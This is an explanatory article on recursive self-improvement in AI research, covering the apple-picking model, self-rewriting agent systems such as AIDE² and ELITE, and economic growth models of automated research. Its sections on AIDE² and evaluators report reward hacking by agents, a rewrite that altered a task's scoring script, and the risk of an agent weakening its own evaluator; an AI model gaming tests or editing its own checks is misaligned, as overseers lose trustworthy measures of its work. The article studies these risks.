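Human work still helps the agents overall. In the same example, let ā be 0.4 and the agents' reach start at 0.3. The loop raises their reach to 0.8, then stops with 10% of the improvements still unmade, all beyond the agents' reach. If humans then raise their share of the higher improvements from 50% to 60%, the loop restarts and raises the agents' reach to about 0.89. But the multiplier has fallen to 0.64, so the loop now adds less to each human contribution.

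### Continuing and accelerating

Cunningham and Shetty call agents' research self-sustaining if each generation's improvement to the next is larger than the one before. This is a condition for acceleration, but a loop can also continue at a constant pace, with every improvement the same size, when the multiplier is exactly 1.

The table starts each loop with a first step of 0.1 and keeps the multiplier constant.

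| Generation | Total gain, multiplier 0.8 | Total gain, multiplier 1 | Total gain, multiplier 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 2.60 |
| Limit | 0.50 | None | None |

With a multiplier of 0.8, the gains are 0.1, 0.08, 0.064 and so on. They add up to 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5, so the loop effectively halts at a total of five times the first gain. After two generations, the three loops are hard to tell apart, especially if the measurements are noisy.

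The total gain can grow without limit even if the multiplier is always below 1, because the multiplier could rise towards 1. For example, steps of 0.1, 0.05, 0.033, 0.025 and so on, where the nth step is 0.1 divided by n, eventually add up to more than any number you choose. This exception has little practical importance, since these steps would take more than 12,000 generations to add up to 1.

Improvement per generation is also different from progress per year. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) proposes a test in which each successor must make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. AI development could fail this test and still progress faster each year, because companies keep adding machines and people share results more widely. A loop with a multiplier of 0.8 could also look dramatic if its first few generations took only weeks.

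### A finite stock ends every run

The multiplier cannot stay above 1 forever if the tree has a finite number of improvements. If that number is S, the agents' reach can never exceed β(S − ā).

For example, suppose the tree has nothing above human height, so S is 1. Let β be 2, let h and ā both be 0.4, and start the agents at a reach of 0.5. The multiplier is 1.2, and reach climbs to 0.6, 0.72, 0.864 and 1.04. By then the agents have picked the whole tree. The last improvements raise their reach to 1.2, and it stops there. A total gain of 2.6, as in the table, would require many improvements that no human could find.

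So the practical question is how much agents improve before a run ends. Even a run that was bound to end would transform AI research if it produced agents that could do well beyond what humans can do.

Burtsev reaches a similar result with a different model, in which the multiplier is the boost that better AI gives to further research, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. As progress approaches the limit of current methods, research gets harder without bound and the multiplier falls towards zero. A breakthrough can raise the limit and start a new run, so progress may come in several bursts.

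Self-improvement loops that eventually die out can still speed up progress. In Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, progress without any loop reaches a chosen level of capability after 24 years. It takes about 21 years with a loop whose number never reaches 1, and about 13 with one whose number rises modestly above 1 for a while. Burtsev chose these settings to show different patterns, and no direct measurements support them.

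### The condition in time horizons

Reach has no natural unit, so Cunningham and Shetty also state the condition in time horizons, a measure that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced. Growth is explosive if each doubling of the agents' time horizon lets them find enough improvements to more than double the next generation's.

Suppose agents go from an 8-hour to a 16-hour time horizon, and each doubling leads to a further 0.8 of a doubling in the next generation. The next two generations reach about 28 and 43 hours, and the series levels off at 256 hours, five doublings above the start. If each doubling led to 1.2 further doublings instead, the fifth generation after the start would already be at about 1,400 hours.

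Whether progress counts as acceleration depends on the unit. In the first series, the time horizon grows by 8, 12 and then 16 hours, which is acceleration in hours, but each gain is a smaller fraction of a doubling than the one before. The limit is 256 hours on either scale. A chart of time horizons in hours can therefore curve upwards for several generations while the self-improvement loop is slowing to a stop.

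Steady doublings of time horizons wouldn't show that the condition is met either, because human research and larger training runs also lengthen them. The condition depends only on the gains that come from agents' discoveries.

### How dense are the remaining improvements?

For given β and h, whether the loop keeps going depends on how many undiscovered improvements lie just beyond the agents' current reach. Nobody has measured this for AI research as a whole, but METR's NanoGPT test comes close to measuring it for one small problem.

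METR reports that GPT-5.5 found a speedup of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 found one of about 1.5%, equal to one or two typical human contributions, while two older models made no real gains. At the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Genewein and colleagues cite for modern models, a 1.5% speedup is about three days of ordinary progress.

The improvements within the agents' reach look small, but the test probably understates them. Earlier agents had already contributed to the starting code, METR thinks its harness was inefficient, and companies can run agents on many other parts of AI development at once.

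The gain in reach from each improvement (β) may also have been small. An improvement that works only on one tiny model doesn't help the next generation of agents, and the contest's maintainer thought the agents' changes were less useful for other models, calling them "mostly fiddling with knobs". The maintainer would have accepted changes that produced about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

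The evidence that many improvements remain is stronger than the evidence that agents can find them. METR notes that, by some measures, training a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, has become about 700 times as efficient, and takes this as a reassuring sign that many more gains are left. Contestants were still inventing new mechanisms late in the speedrun. In 2026, for example, METR classed a new way of feeding pairs of neighbouring words into the model as a deep idea, and saw no clear precedent for a mechanism that another record had introduced shortly before. These discoveries show that there were still new ideas to find, but not how hard the remaining ones will be for agents to find.

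Density probably also differs between fields. That could help explain why, in the records that METR (2026) collected, discovery sped up for software vulnerabilities but not for optimisation.

Some parts of AI development have little room for improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of low-level code that already runs at 50% efficiency, so it can become at most twice as fast. The paper also points out that improving one part becomes less valuable when another part limits the whole. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power, and agents can improve only one. Making it 10 times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed from 100 units to 55, but making it 100 times as efficient cuts the total only to 50.5. In the apple-picking model, β would fall as agents finished the easy part. The paper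 calls the result a "growth spurt", a loop that accelerates for a while and then stalls.

### What researchers would have to measure

An AI company could estimate the multiplier directly. It would run its older agents on its current best code until they stopped finding improvements, then run the newer agents from that point and record what they added. This would measure the new improvements within reach, (1−h)f(λ), as a single quantity. To estimate β, the company would train the next agents both with and without those additions and compare what each version could find.

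The second half is expensive, because it needs two versions of the next model, and tests on small models are only a rough substitute.

Companies have published only small parts of this information. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to report what share of their technical advances AI produces and how well autonomous agents do on real training problems. Burtsev would add β, the share of agents' potential gains that survives testing and deployment and reaches the next system. A company whose agents find many improvements but whose engineers have time to check only a few would have a low β. In a note on the economics paper, METR (2026) says the most uncertain relationship is how better models affect the rate of algorithmic progress. It lists many reasons an acceleration might not last but does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

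Even a good estimate might not apply for long. A commentary on Cunningham and Shetty's work, *An Apple Picking Model for AI R&D*, argues that experiments run now, while AI still cannot do all of AI research, may reveal little about what happens once it can. The equations give one reason to take this seriously, because the factor (1−h) disappears when agents pass human height. If humans have picked half of the improvements below that height, and the density and β stay the same above it, the multiplier doubles from 0.8 to 1.6. But no one knows how dense improvements are above human height, and they could just as well be sparser there.

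### When the tree or the computing power grows

So far the tree has been fixed, but human discoveries can add to it. Suppose the loop has a multiplier of 0.8, and human work adds enough low improvements to raise the agents' reach by 0.02 in every generation. The steps then settle at 0.1 each instead of shrinking to nothing, with 0.02 coming from humans and 0.08 from the loop. If the human discoveries stop, the agents gain another 0.4 in total and then halt. Such a loop could look self-sustaining for years while still depending on human research.

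Agents' discoveries could also open up new improvements, which would raise the multiplier. If every four improvements that agents make expose one more within their reach, each improvement leads on average to 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 and so on, or about 1.33 improvements including itself. A multiplier of 0.8 would then become 1.07, and gains that would have shrunk with each generation would grow instead. Whether agents' discoveries lead to others therefore matters as much as how many they make, but lists of records rarely show whether one discovery led to another.

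More computing power can also raise reach, for instance by allowing a larger model. If it adds 0.02 in every generation, the arithmetic is the same as for human discoveries, and the steps again settle at 0.1. This gain involves no human research, so the loop counts as sustained as long as the supply of chips keeps growing. Cunningham and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which AI must accelerate its own progress without any growth in computing power or human labour.

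Computing power may also change how much an improvement is worth, because new algorithms tend to help more as models grow, according to *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*. Researchers usually treat capability as algorithmic efficiency times training compute, so with 10 units of compute, raising efficiency from 10 to 20 raises capability from 100 to 200. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which efficiency beyond the level of compute has no effect, so capability stays at 100 until the company buys more chips. Real AI development is probably somewhere between these two cases. The closer it is to the extreme case, the faster β would fall in a loop that improved algorithms without adding compute.

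### An algorithm searching for a better algorithm

*An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, an earlier work by the pseudonymous writer niplav, treats every possible algorithm as a point in a landscape, where a point's height is the algorithm's strength as a searcher. The program starts at a random point. At each step its resources grow by 0.1%, it moves to a better neighbouring point if there is one, and it then checks every point in a surrounding box. The box is larger for stronger algorithms and greater resources. If the program finds a stronger algorithm in the box, it becomes that algorithm. The search can therefore get stuck when there is nothing better in reach, then escape once the box has grown enough to include a stronger algorithm.

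This is the same feedback as in the apple-picking model, since a better searcher can search further. But the landscape has valleys, so a program can get stuck on a local peak with nothing better in its box. It then improves only through its slowly growing resources. The box may eventually grow large enough to include a higher peak, and the program then jumps to it.

niplav ran the model once in each of 14 landscapes, for 2,048 steps each. Nine runs had sudden jumps after the first step, and five of those had more than one. In one run, a late jump made the program about 16 times stronger. In another, the program climbed to a peak within four steps and then gained only the 0.1% a step from added resources.

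A valley is a range of difficulty with almost no improvements to find, followed by a dense cluster of harder ones. The multiplier falls to nearly zero in the valley, so agents stall there until human research or more computing power gets them past it. A stall is therefore poor evidence that no improvements remain, and a measured multiplier is reliable only near the difficulty at which researchers measured it.

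The jumps themselves are weak evidence about real AI because niplav generated the landscape with a method for drawing artificial mountains. That method gives most points similar heights, whereas most real algorithms are probably useless and a few are excellent. In a later comment, niplav said they no longer endorsed the post that much.

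## What happens when research agents rewrite their own code?

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gave an exact mathematical design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for improvements, once it has proved that the rewrite will help.

The machine has a part that works on its tasks and a part that searches for proofs. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites, each with a proof about it, until one proof establishes that

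expected future reward if the machine makes this rewrite now > expected future reward if it does not

The machine then makes the rewrite, which may also replace the proof searcher. A rewrite has to be better than continuing to search, taking into account everything the machine might find by searching longer.

This standard is very hard to meet. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. As Schmidhuber acknowledges, the machine must therefore ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove, including those whose proofs would take too long to find. Proof is even harder with language models, because the effect of a change depends on how the model responds to it. A new testing tool might improve an agent's performance on one kind of task and worsen it on another, and nobody knows how to prove in advance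 which will happen.

### Tests instead of proofs

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested changes to an agent's code instead of requiring proof that they would help. The system started with one simple coding agent. In each of 80 rounds, an agent read the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The system tested each new version and kept any that could still edit code, because a weak version sometimes leads to a strong one. The best score on SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix real software problems, rose from 20% to 50% with no change to the underlying model.

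Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent did all the rewriting. That version's gains tapered off quickly, while the version in which improved agents did the rewriting kept gaining. This is evidence that the agents had become better at improving agents. But the original agent was deliberately basic, with only two tools, so it had a lot of room to improve, both at its tasks and at rewriting agents.

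The rules for choosing which agent to rewrite stayed fixed. *Hyperagents* (2026) goes further by making the procedure that generates new agents editable as well.

*Harness Self-Evolution* (Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's ability to write useful harness updates is not reliably correlated with its ability to benefit from them or to solve tasks. Zhang and colleagues may therefore be wrong to assume that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at rewriting itself. For this reason, *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, counts a system as strictly recursive only if its changed improvement process makes the next improvement better than an unchanged process would, and it finds that few systems meet this test.

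### AIDE², an agent for AI research

In AIDE², a system built by the company Weco AI, agents that do AI research rewrite their own code. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao et al., 2026) describes the system as two nested loops.

In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code and a score to raise, such as the accuracy of a machine-learning model. It edits and runs the code until it has spent a fixed number of dollars, then submits one solution. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. The system runs the rewritten agent on a fixed set of tasks and keeps the rewrite if the agent's grade is the best so far:

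grade = average score of the submitted solutions on hidden data

The research agent sees only a public score from separate data while it works, so it cannot tune its solutions to the hidden data. Hiding the data matters because about a quarter of the rewrites that the system graded and rejected had beaten the best agent so far on the public score. The fixed budget also stops an agent from earning a better grade by spending more.

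The main run lasted eight days and produced 99 rewrites of the original agent. The system accepted seven of them, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which its engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

The original agent always built on its highest-scoring solution and put its whole history into every prompt. The final agent rotates among five strategies, some cautious and some aggressive. Every five steps, it takes the best solution so far and develops it further with a different strategy. It also keeps only a short summary of its history, which made prompts 7 to 50 times shorter by the end of a run and left more of the budget for experiments.

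These changes are sensible, but some of them fixed obvious weaknesses, because the original agent was a stripped-down version of an older Weco product. For example, the original sometimes failed because its history had grown too long for the model to read. Many of the rejected rewrites resembled textbook search methods.

Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four outside benchmarks that had played no part in selection. Higher scores are better.

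| Benchmark | Original agent | After 47 steps | Final agent (85 steps) | Weco's production agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 | 1713 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research code) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

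The final agent clearly outperforms the original agent on the first three benchmarks, but it decisively beats the production agent only on ALE-Bench. Its leads over the production agent on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench are about as large as the measurement error or smaller, and the weather result comes from one task with three attempts per agent.

Most of the gains came early. The system accepted two more rewrites after step 47, but only the ALE-Bench score rose noticeably. The second half of the run brought little improvement on tasks that weren't used for selection.

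The research agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash throughout, and the rewriting agent on Claude Opus 4.7. When Srikanth and colleagues later put stronger models into the original and final harnesses, the final harness still helped on ALE-Bench, where Gemini 3 Flash in the final harness beat Claude Fable 5 in the original one. On MLE-Bench, however, Fable 5 did about equally well in either, so a better harness may add little to a strong model on some tasks.

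### Less reward hacking

A loop that selects for high scores could produce agents that are good at reward hacking, which means raising the score without achieving what it was meant to measure. Srikanth and colleagues checked for this with a task the loop had never used. Agents had to speed up small routines that run on AI chips, and saw only how fast each routine ran in isolation. The researchers then put the routines into real training programs and counted a case as reward hacking if the routine crashed there or lost more than half its apparent speedup.

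The rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the production agent. Nobody had selected for a lower rate, although the hidden grade did reward solutions that worked beyond the public score. The test had only 38 cases, so the final agent's lead over the production agent is about three cases. The definition also counts failures where the agent didn't try to cheat, since a routine can be fast in isolation but useless in a larger program.

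One rewrite changed the evaluation itself. One task's scoring script failed completely whenever a single test case failed, and the final agent includes a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues present the patch as a repair rather than an exploit, which seems fair. But some of the rise in the grade may have come from fixing the script rather than from better research, and an agent that can fix a scoring script might also be able to weaken one.

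### Did the agents become better at improving agents?

In the main run of AIDE², Weco's production agent did all the rewriting of another agent's code. Each round edited the last accepted rewrite, but the production agent never improved. The run therefore shows that a good agent built by people can keep improving another agent, which is not recursive self-improvement in the strict sense.

Srikanth and colleagues tested the missing step separately in an "ignition test". They started six 50-step runs from the agent that the main run had reached at step 47. That agent rewrote its own code in three runs, and the production agent rewrote it in the other three. The average final grade was 0.780 for the self-rewriting runs and 0.782 for the others. The self-rewriting runs came close to their final level after about 20 steps, and the others after about 40, but the researchers consider three runs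 of each kind too few to tell whether either agent is better at improving the code.

The near-tie does not rule out that the agents got better at improving agents. The original research agent was never tested as the rewriter, so the step-47 agent may well be better in that role. Running the original agent as the rewriter would be the swap test that Chen, Zhu and Zheng recommend, and it would cost about as much as the ignition test. Still, a tie with the production agent is not enough for an accelerating loop, in which each generation must gain more than the last. If improvements get harder to find, even a steady pace requires agents that get better at finding them.

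*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that self-revision levels off whenever the set of changes an agent can reach stays fixed, and can keep accelerating only if that set grows. The apple-picking model gives a similar explanation. The paper finds that coding agents do level off, but human programmers also did before they had AI tools, so the data cannot show that a fixed set of reachable changes is the cause.

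### How good does the evaluator have to be?

Most proposed changes don't help, so a self-improving system depends on rejecting them. Suppose an evaluator accepts 90% of the changes that help and a small share of those that don't. The table shows what share of the accepted changes help.

| Proposals that really help | Evaluator wrongly accepts 5% of the rest | Evaluator wrongly accepts 0.5% of the rest |
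|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 49% | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 65% |

As improvements become rarer, mistakes make up a larger share of the changes that the same evaluator accepts. A loop that has used up its easy improvements therefore needs a more accurate evaluator to keep its accepted changes as reliable as before.

This helps explain why gains are strongest where a computer can check success. A program that runs a test or times a routine can easily repeat the measurement until chance has little effect, and a persuasive explanation cannot change the result. Judging whether a research question is worth asking takes much longer, and experts disagree about the answer.

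Even mechanical scores can be noisy. In AIDE², a research agent's results vary from run to run, and so do the scores of its solutions. The system always keeps the agent with the highest score so far, so one lucky result can make it adopt a worse agent, which every later rewrite builds on. Several rejected rewrites fell short of the best agent by less than the normal variation between runs. Some accepted ones may have won by similarly small margins, which could be one reason the later rewrites hardly improved the outside scores.

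When a system judges its own work, the judge may also miss the same flaws as whatever produced the work. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) found that one AI reviewer accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. A loop guided by that reviewer could raise its acceptance rate by making papers more typical of AI writing.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Schmid calls verification the bottleneck for this reason. He argues that, for now, an agent must not control its own evaluator, because it could raise its score by weakening the test. But he also thinks real recursion requires the system to make its tests harder over time while remaining unable to cheat on them. In his view, no public system meets both requirements.

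### Can a loop do without scores?

In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) tried self-improvement without task scores. In their system, ELITE, an agent looks for weaknesses in its own code and proposes seven improvements. It builds each one separately, then reads all seven versions and writes a new agent combining the parts that work well together. Simple automatic checks confirm that the new agent runs and can use its tools, but nothing measures how well it solves tasks until the process is over.

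Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses agents to rewrite according to how well their descendants perform. The two Gödel machines guided their search with scores on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. All the agents in the table ran on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| System | The 60 tasks | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
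|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| ELITE without automatic checks | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% |

The systems that used scores gained more than 26 points on the 60 tasks they practised on and almost nothing on the other two benchmarks. They had mostly adapted to the practice tasks. ELITE did nearly as well on those tasks without practising on them, and its gains transferred better to the other benchmarks. With a different model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, the systems that used scores transferred more of their gains, but ELITE still did better on both of the other benchmarks.

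A self-improving agent does not always need a score, and a narrow one can mislead it. ELITE still needs some kind of evaluator, because its gains disappeared without the automatic checks. It also relies on the model's judgement about which code changes look useful. That may work well for coding tools, where models have seen many good examples, and less well for research that nobody has done before.

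ELITE's progress within a single run also seems to slow down rather than accelerate. In one ten-generation run that Ren and colleagues scored afterwards, the first accepted update raised the agent's score from 60% to 81.7%. Four more accepted updates added only 5 points in total, and two of them made the agent worse, which the system did not detect. Gains were more evenly spread in a run with Claude Opus 5.5 and a better starting harness, where the score rose from 71.7% to 73.3% after one accepted update, 80% after three and 83.3% after six. The agent was scored on 60 tasks, each worth 1.7 points, so differences of this size are uncertain.

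### Can evaluators improve along with agents?

The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which changes both the agent and the test used to evaluate it, is named after a hypothesis in biology that species must keep evolving because their competitors do. In the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis*, Iacob argues that a fixed test limits how far an agent can improve.

In each stage of the search, one fixed AI evaluator scores the agents while the system develops rival evaluators. The system tests these rivals against trusted answers, such as human grades for mathematical proofs. At the end of the stage, the best rival replaces the current evaluator if it scores higher on those answers. The system then deletes all scores that depended on the old evaluator, because they would not be comparable with new ones.

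Iacob and colleagues added an evolving code reviewer to a search on DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks that already has automatic tests. At low reasoning effort, the resulting agent solved 82.1% of tasks it had not seen during the search, compared with 75.0% for the agent from a search with a fixed evaluator. The two searches did about equally well at equal cost until the one with the fixed evaluator stopped finding improvements. The other kept improving. A changing evaluator can get a search past a point where it would otherwise stall, at least in this one comparison.

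The results are weaker where no automatic test exists. In one experiment, agents wrote scientific papers for a panel of four AI reviewers. At equal search cost, the panel accepted 38.8% of papers from the new system's writer and 21.8% from a writer trained against a fixed reviewer. But the reviewers' standards differed widely, with individual acceptance rates for the new writer's papers ranging from 2% to 81%. No human reviewed any of the papers. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, human experts judged two papers written by agents and rejected both.

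In another experiment, agents wrote proofs for problems like those at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The new system's best agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a system designed by people. But one of the three graders came from the new system itself, and without that grader the lead disappeared, with scores of 4.03 and 4.08 respectively. The new agent still beat an agent from a search with a fixed grader.

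Iacob and colleagues had more success correcting a biased evaluator. Whenever their system replaced a paper reviewer, it collected the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates and still agreed with 80% of the known decisions. However, it was less accurate overall than the biased reviewer, and the method assumes that most of the collected papers deserved rejection.

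People who expect evaluators to keep up with agents can point out that the same skills help with writing code and finding faults in it, so a system that gets better at one may well get better at the other. In the DeepSWE run, 83% of the accepted code changes were to parts that the coder and the reviewer shared.

The trusted answers, which come from people or fixed tests, are harder to replace. Iacob and colleagues accept that such answers may limit how good an evaluator can become. Their reward for rejecting AI-written papers is an attempt to get past that limit, but people chose that reward too. AI research has an advantage here because a developer can train the next model and measure whether it is better. This test doesn't require expert opinion about which ideas are good, but at full scale it can take months, which is far too long to run it for every change an agent proposes.

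## What do economic models of AI research predict?

Economists studied whether research can keep up its pace long before agents did any of it. Most of their models of AI research build on an equation that Charles Jones published in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995):

Ȧ = δL^s·A^(1−b)

A is the level of technology, which in models of AI usually means algorithmic efficiency, and Ȧ is how much A rises per year. L is the number of researchers and δ is their basic productivity. The exponent s represents duplication. If s is 0.7, twice as many researchers make only about 1.6 times as much progress, because some of them repeat each other's work. The exponent b represents fishing out. The larger b is, the faster ideas become harder to find.

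Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

Ȧ/A = δL^s·A^(−b)

If b is above zero and the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows as technology improves. If b is 0.5, the growth rate halves each time A quadruples. Steady growth therefore requires a growing research workforce. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence of this in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

### When AI supplies the researchers

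Suppose agents can do research as well as people, and A measures how efficiently they use computing power. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many agents. The research workforce is then L = C·A, where C is computing power, and Jones's equation becomes

Ȧ = δC^s·A^(1+s−b)

The growth rate is now δC^s·A^(s−b). A higher A still makes the next ideas harder to find, but it also provides more researchers. With computing power fixed, growth accelerates if s is greater than b and slows if s is less than b.

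Each doubling of A takes 2^−(s−b) times as long as the one before, which is 0.87 times if s−b is 0.2 and 1.15 times if it is −0.2. The table shows the total time, counting the first doubling as 1.

| Doublings of A | s−b = 0.2 | s−b = 0 | s−b = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 4.4 | 6 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 10 | 20 |
| Infinitely many | 7.7 | Never | Never |

After three doublings, which make A eight times as high, the accelerating and slowing cases are still less than one doubling time apart.

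Economists modelled this kind of feedback before they applied it to AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* cites Michael Kremer (1993), who found that over the last million years the growth rate of the human population rose roughly in proportion to its size. In Kremer's equations, too, population and technology reach infinity at a finite date.

Few if any researchers expect AI to reach an infinite level at a finite date, as the equation predicts. Researchers instead expect the equation to stop fitting before that date. The infinite result also depends on the equation's form. If Ȧ equaled A·log(A), A would grow faster than any exponential but remain finite at every date.

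The equation with L = C·A describes a growing number of equally able agents whose intelligence never changes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats the equation as something like a lower bound because agents could also spend some of their effort on making their successors more intelligent.

### Speeding up researchers or replacing them

Cunningham and Shetty sort most models of AI research into two families. In speed-up models, AI does some research tasks and people do the rest. If AI made 80% of the work instantaneous, research would go five times as fast, and people would then limit the pace until AI took over more tasks. These models can still predict explosive growth.

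Thomas Kwa of METR built a forecasting model of AI research. According to METR's *Notes*, the model has only eight parameters, and in February 2026 it predicted that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. It is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues updated in December 2025.

The AI Futures Model assigns both people and AI systems a level of "research taste", roughly skill at choosing what to try. Cunningham and Shetty therefore treat the model as an exception to their two families. Better taste produces more progress from the same number of experiments, so in Jones's equation it would act more like a rise in δ than a rise in L.

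In replacement models, AI can already do everything human researchers do, and progress depends on how many copies of it the available chips can run. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the idea with the example of an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers make AI twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers.

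Suppose AI agents write one paper a month, the first doubling of efficiency takes 2 papers, and each doubling also doubles the rate at which they write papers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If the next two take only 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency would become infinite after 8 months if the pattern continued. The pace stays constant if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

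Eth and Davidson use a parameter r for the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. They assume the first software doubling after full automation takes a month. If r were 3, the next three doublings would take about 19, 12 and 8 days.

With r at 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, but software would still improve about 30-fold within a year. Eth and Davidson think this may be similar to the current yearly rate of progress in leading AI systems, including gains from more and better chips.

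They conclude that r is probably above 1, so full automation of AI research could lead to accelerating progress even without more chips. They also expect r to fall eventually, as software approaches physical limits.

### Feedback between fields

A feedback loop that is too weak in one field may be strong enough when progress in each of several fields speeds up research in the others. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several connected fields and includes the extra research that a richer economy can pay for.

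Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises the yearly gain in software by 0.8% and in hardware by 0.3%, while a 1% improvement in hardware raises the yearly gain in hardware by 0.8% and in software by 0.3%. Neither field's growth can accelerate alone, because 0.8 is less than 1. But if both improve by 1%, the yearly gain in each rises by 1.1%, so growth accelerates. With more fields, growth accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects, which measures their combined strength, is above 1.

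Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation that assumed full automation of software research and 5% automation of research in other fields. Growth became infinite within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this result as long as automation spread fast enough. Current agents have not yet achieved the full automation of software research that the simulation assumes.

### Is the feedback strong enough now?

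Cunningham and colleagues do not assume that AI can replace researchers. They measure the strength of each link in the loop and multiply them together. AI progress accelerates without more people or chips if

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it is about 1, because efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year.

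The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many capability tests into one score. On this index, tripling a model's training compute adds about 7 points. If tripling algorithmic efficiency does the same, each extra point would have to add about 15% to research effort for progress to accelerate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic about 15% more productive at research.

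The actual figure appears to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. AI also speeds up only the human part of research, so total research effort should rise by less than the engineers' productivity.

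The 9% figure is an average, and the response is probably growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 points, the response would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a note by two of the paper's co-authors, calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

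An acceleration could also be narrow, because the loop only requires AI to get better at improving algorithms. If other work depends on data that is hard to collect, AI could improve rapidly at writing training code but slowly at running a business.

### The apple-picking model inside Jones's equation

Cunningham and Shetty show that the apple-picking model fits Jones's equation if technology depends on the share of improvements remaining in this way:

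A = [ln(1/improvements remaining)]^(1/b)

When only humans search, the share remaining is e^(−r_H·x_H), where x_H is total spending on humans and r_H is their search rate. The logarithm is then just r_H·x_H, so

A = (r_H·x_H)^(1/b)

Each doubling of total human effort multiplies A by the same factor, 2^(1/b), which economists call a constant elasticity. Proportional returns to human effort therefore do not fall, even though each equal gain takes more effort than the last.

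Adding agents gives

A = [r_H·x_H + ln(1/(λe^(−r_A·x_A) + 1−λ))]^(1/b)

The human term can grow without limit, while the agent term grows quickly at first but cannot exceed ln(1/(1−λ)), because agents can find only a share λ of the improvements. In the earlier example, where λ is 0.6, the limit is 0.92. The human term reaches that limit at the crossing point of 9.2 units, so this generation of agents can replace at most 9.2 units of human work.

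In this version, A has no upper limit even though the tree has a finite number of improvements. The logarithm keeps rising as the share remaining approaches zero, so going from 2% remaining to 1% adds as much to the bracket as going from 100% to 50%. A would have a ceiling if the modeller assumed that the last improvements were worth little.

### Why one number predicts lasting acceleration

If a company spends one unit a year on the agents in this example, then in the first year they do the same amount of research as humans would for 4.8 units. A forecaster who treats the agents as extra researchers would expect them to contribute that much every year.

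| Years | Human spending replaced, if agents count as researchers | Human spending replaced, apple-picking model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 14 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 24 | 9.1 |
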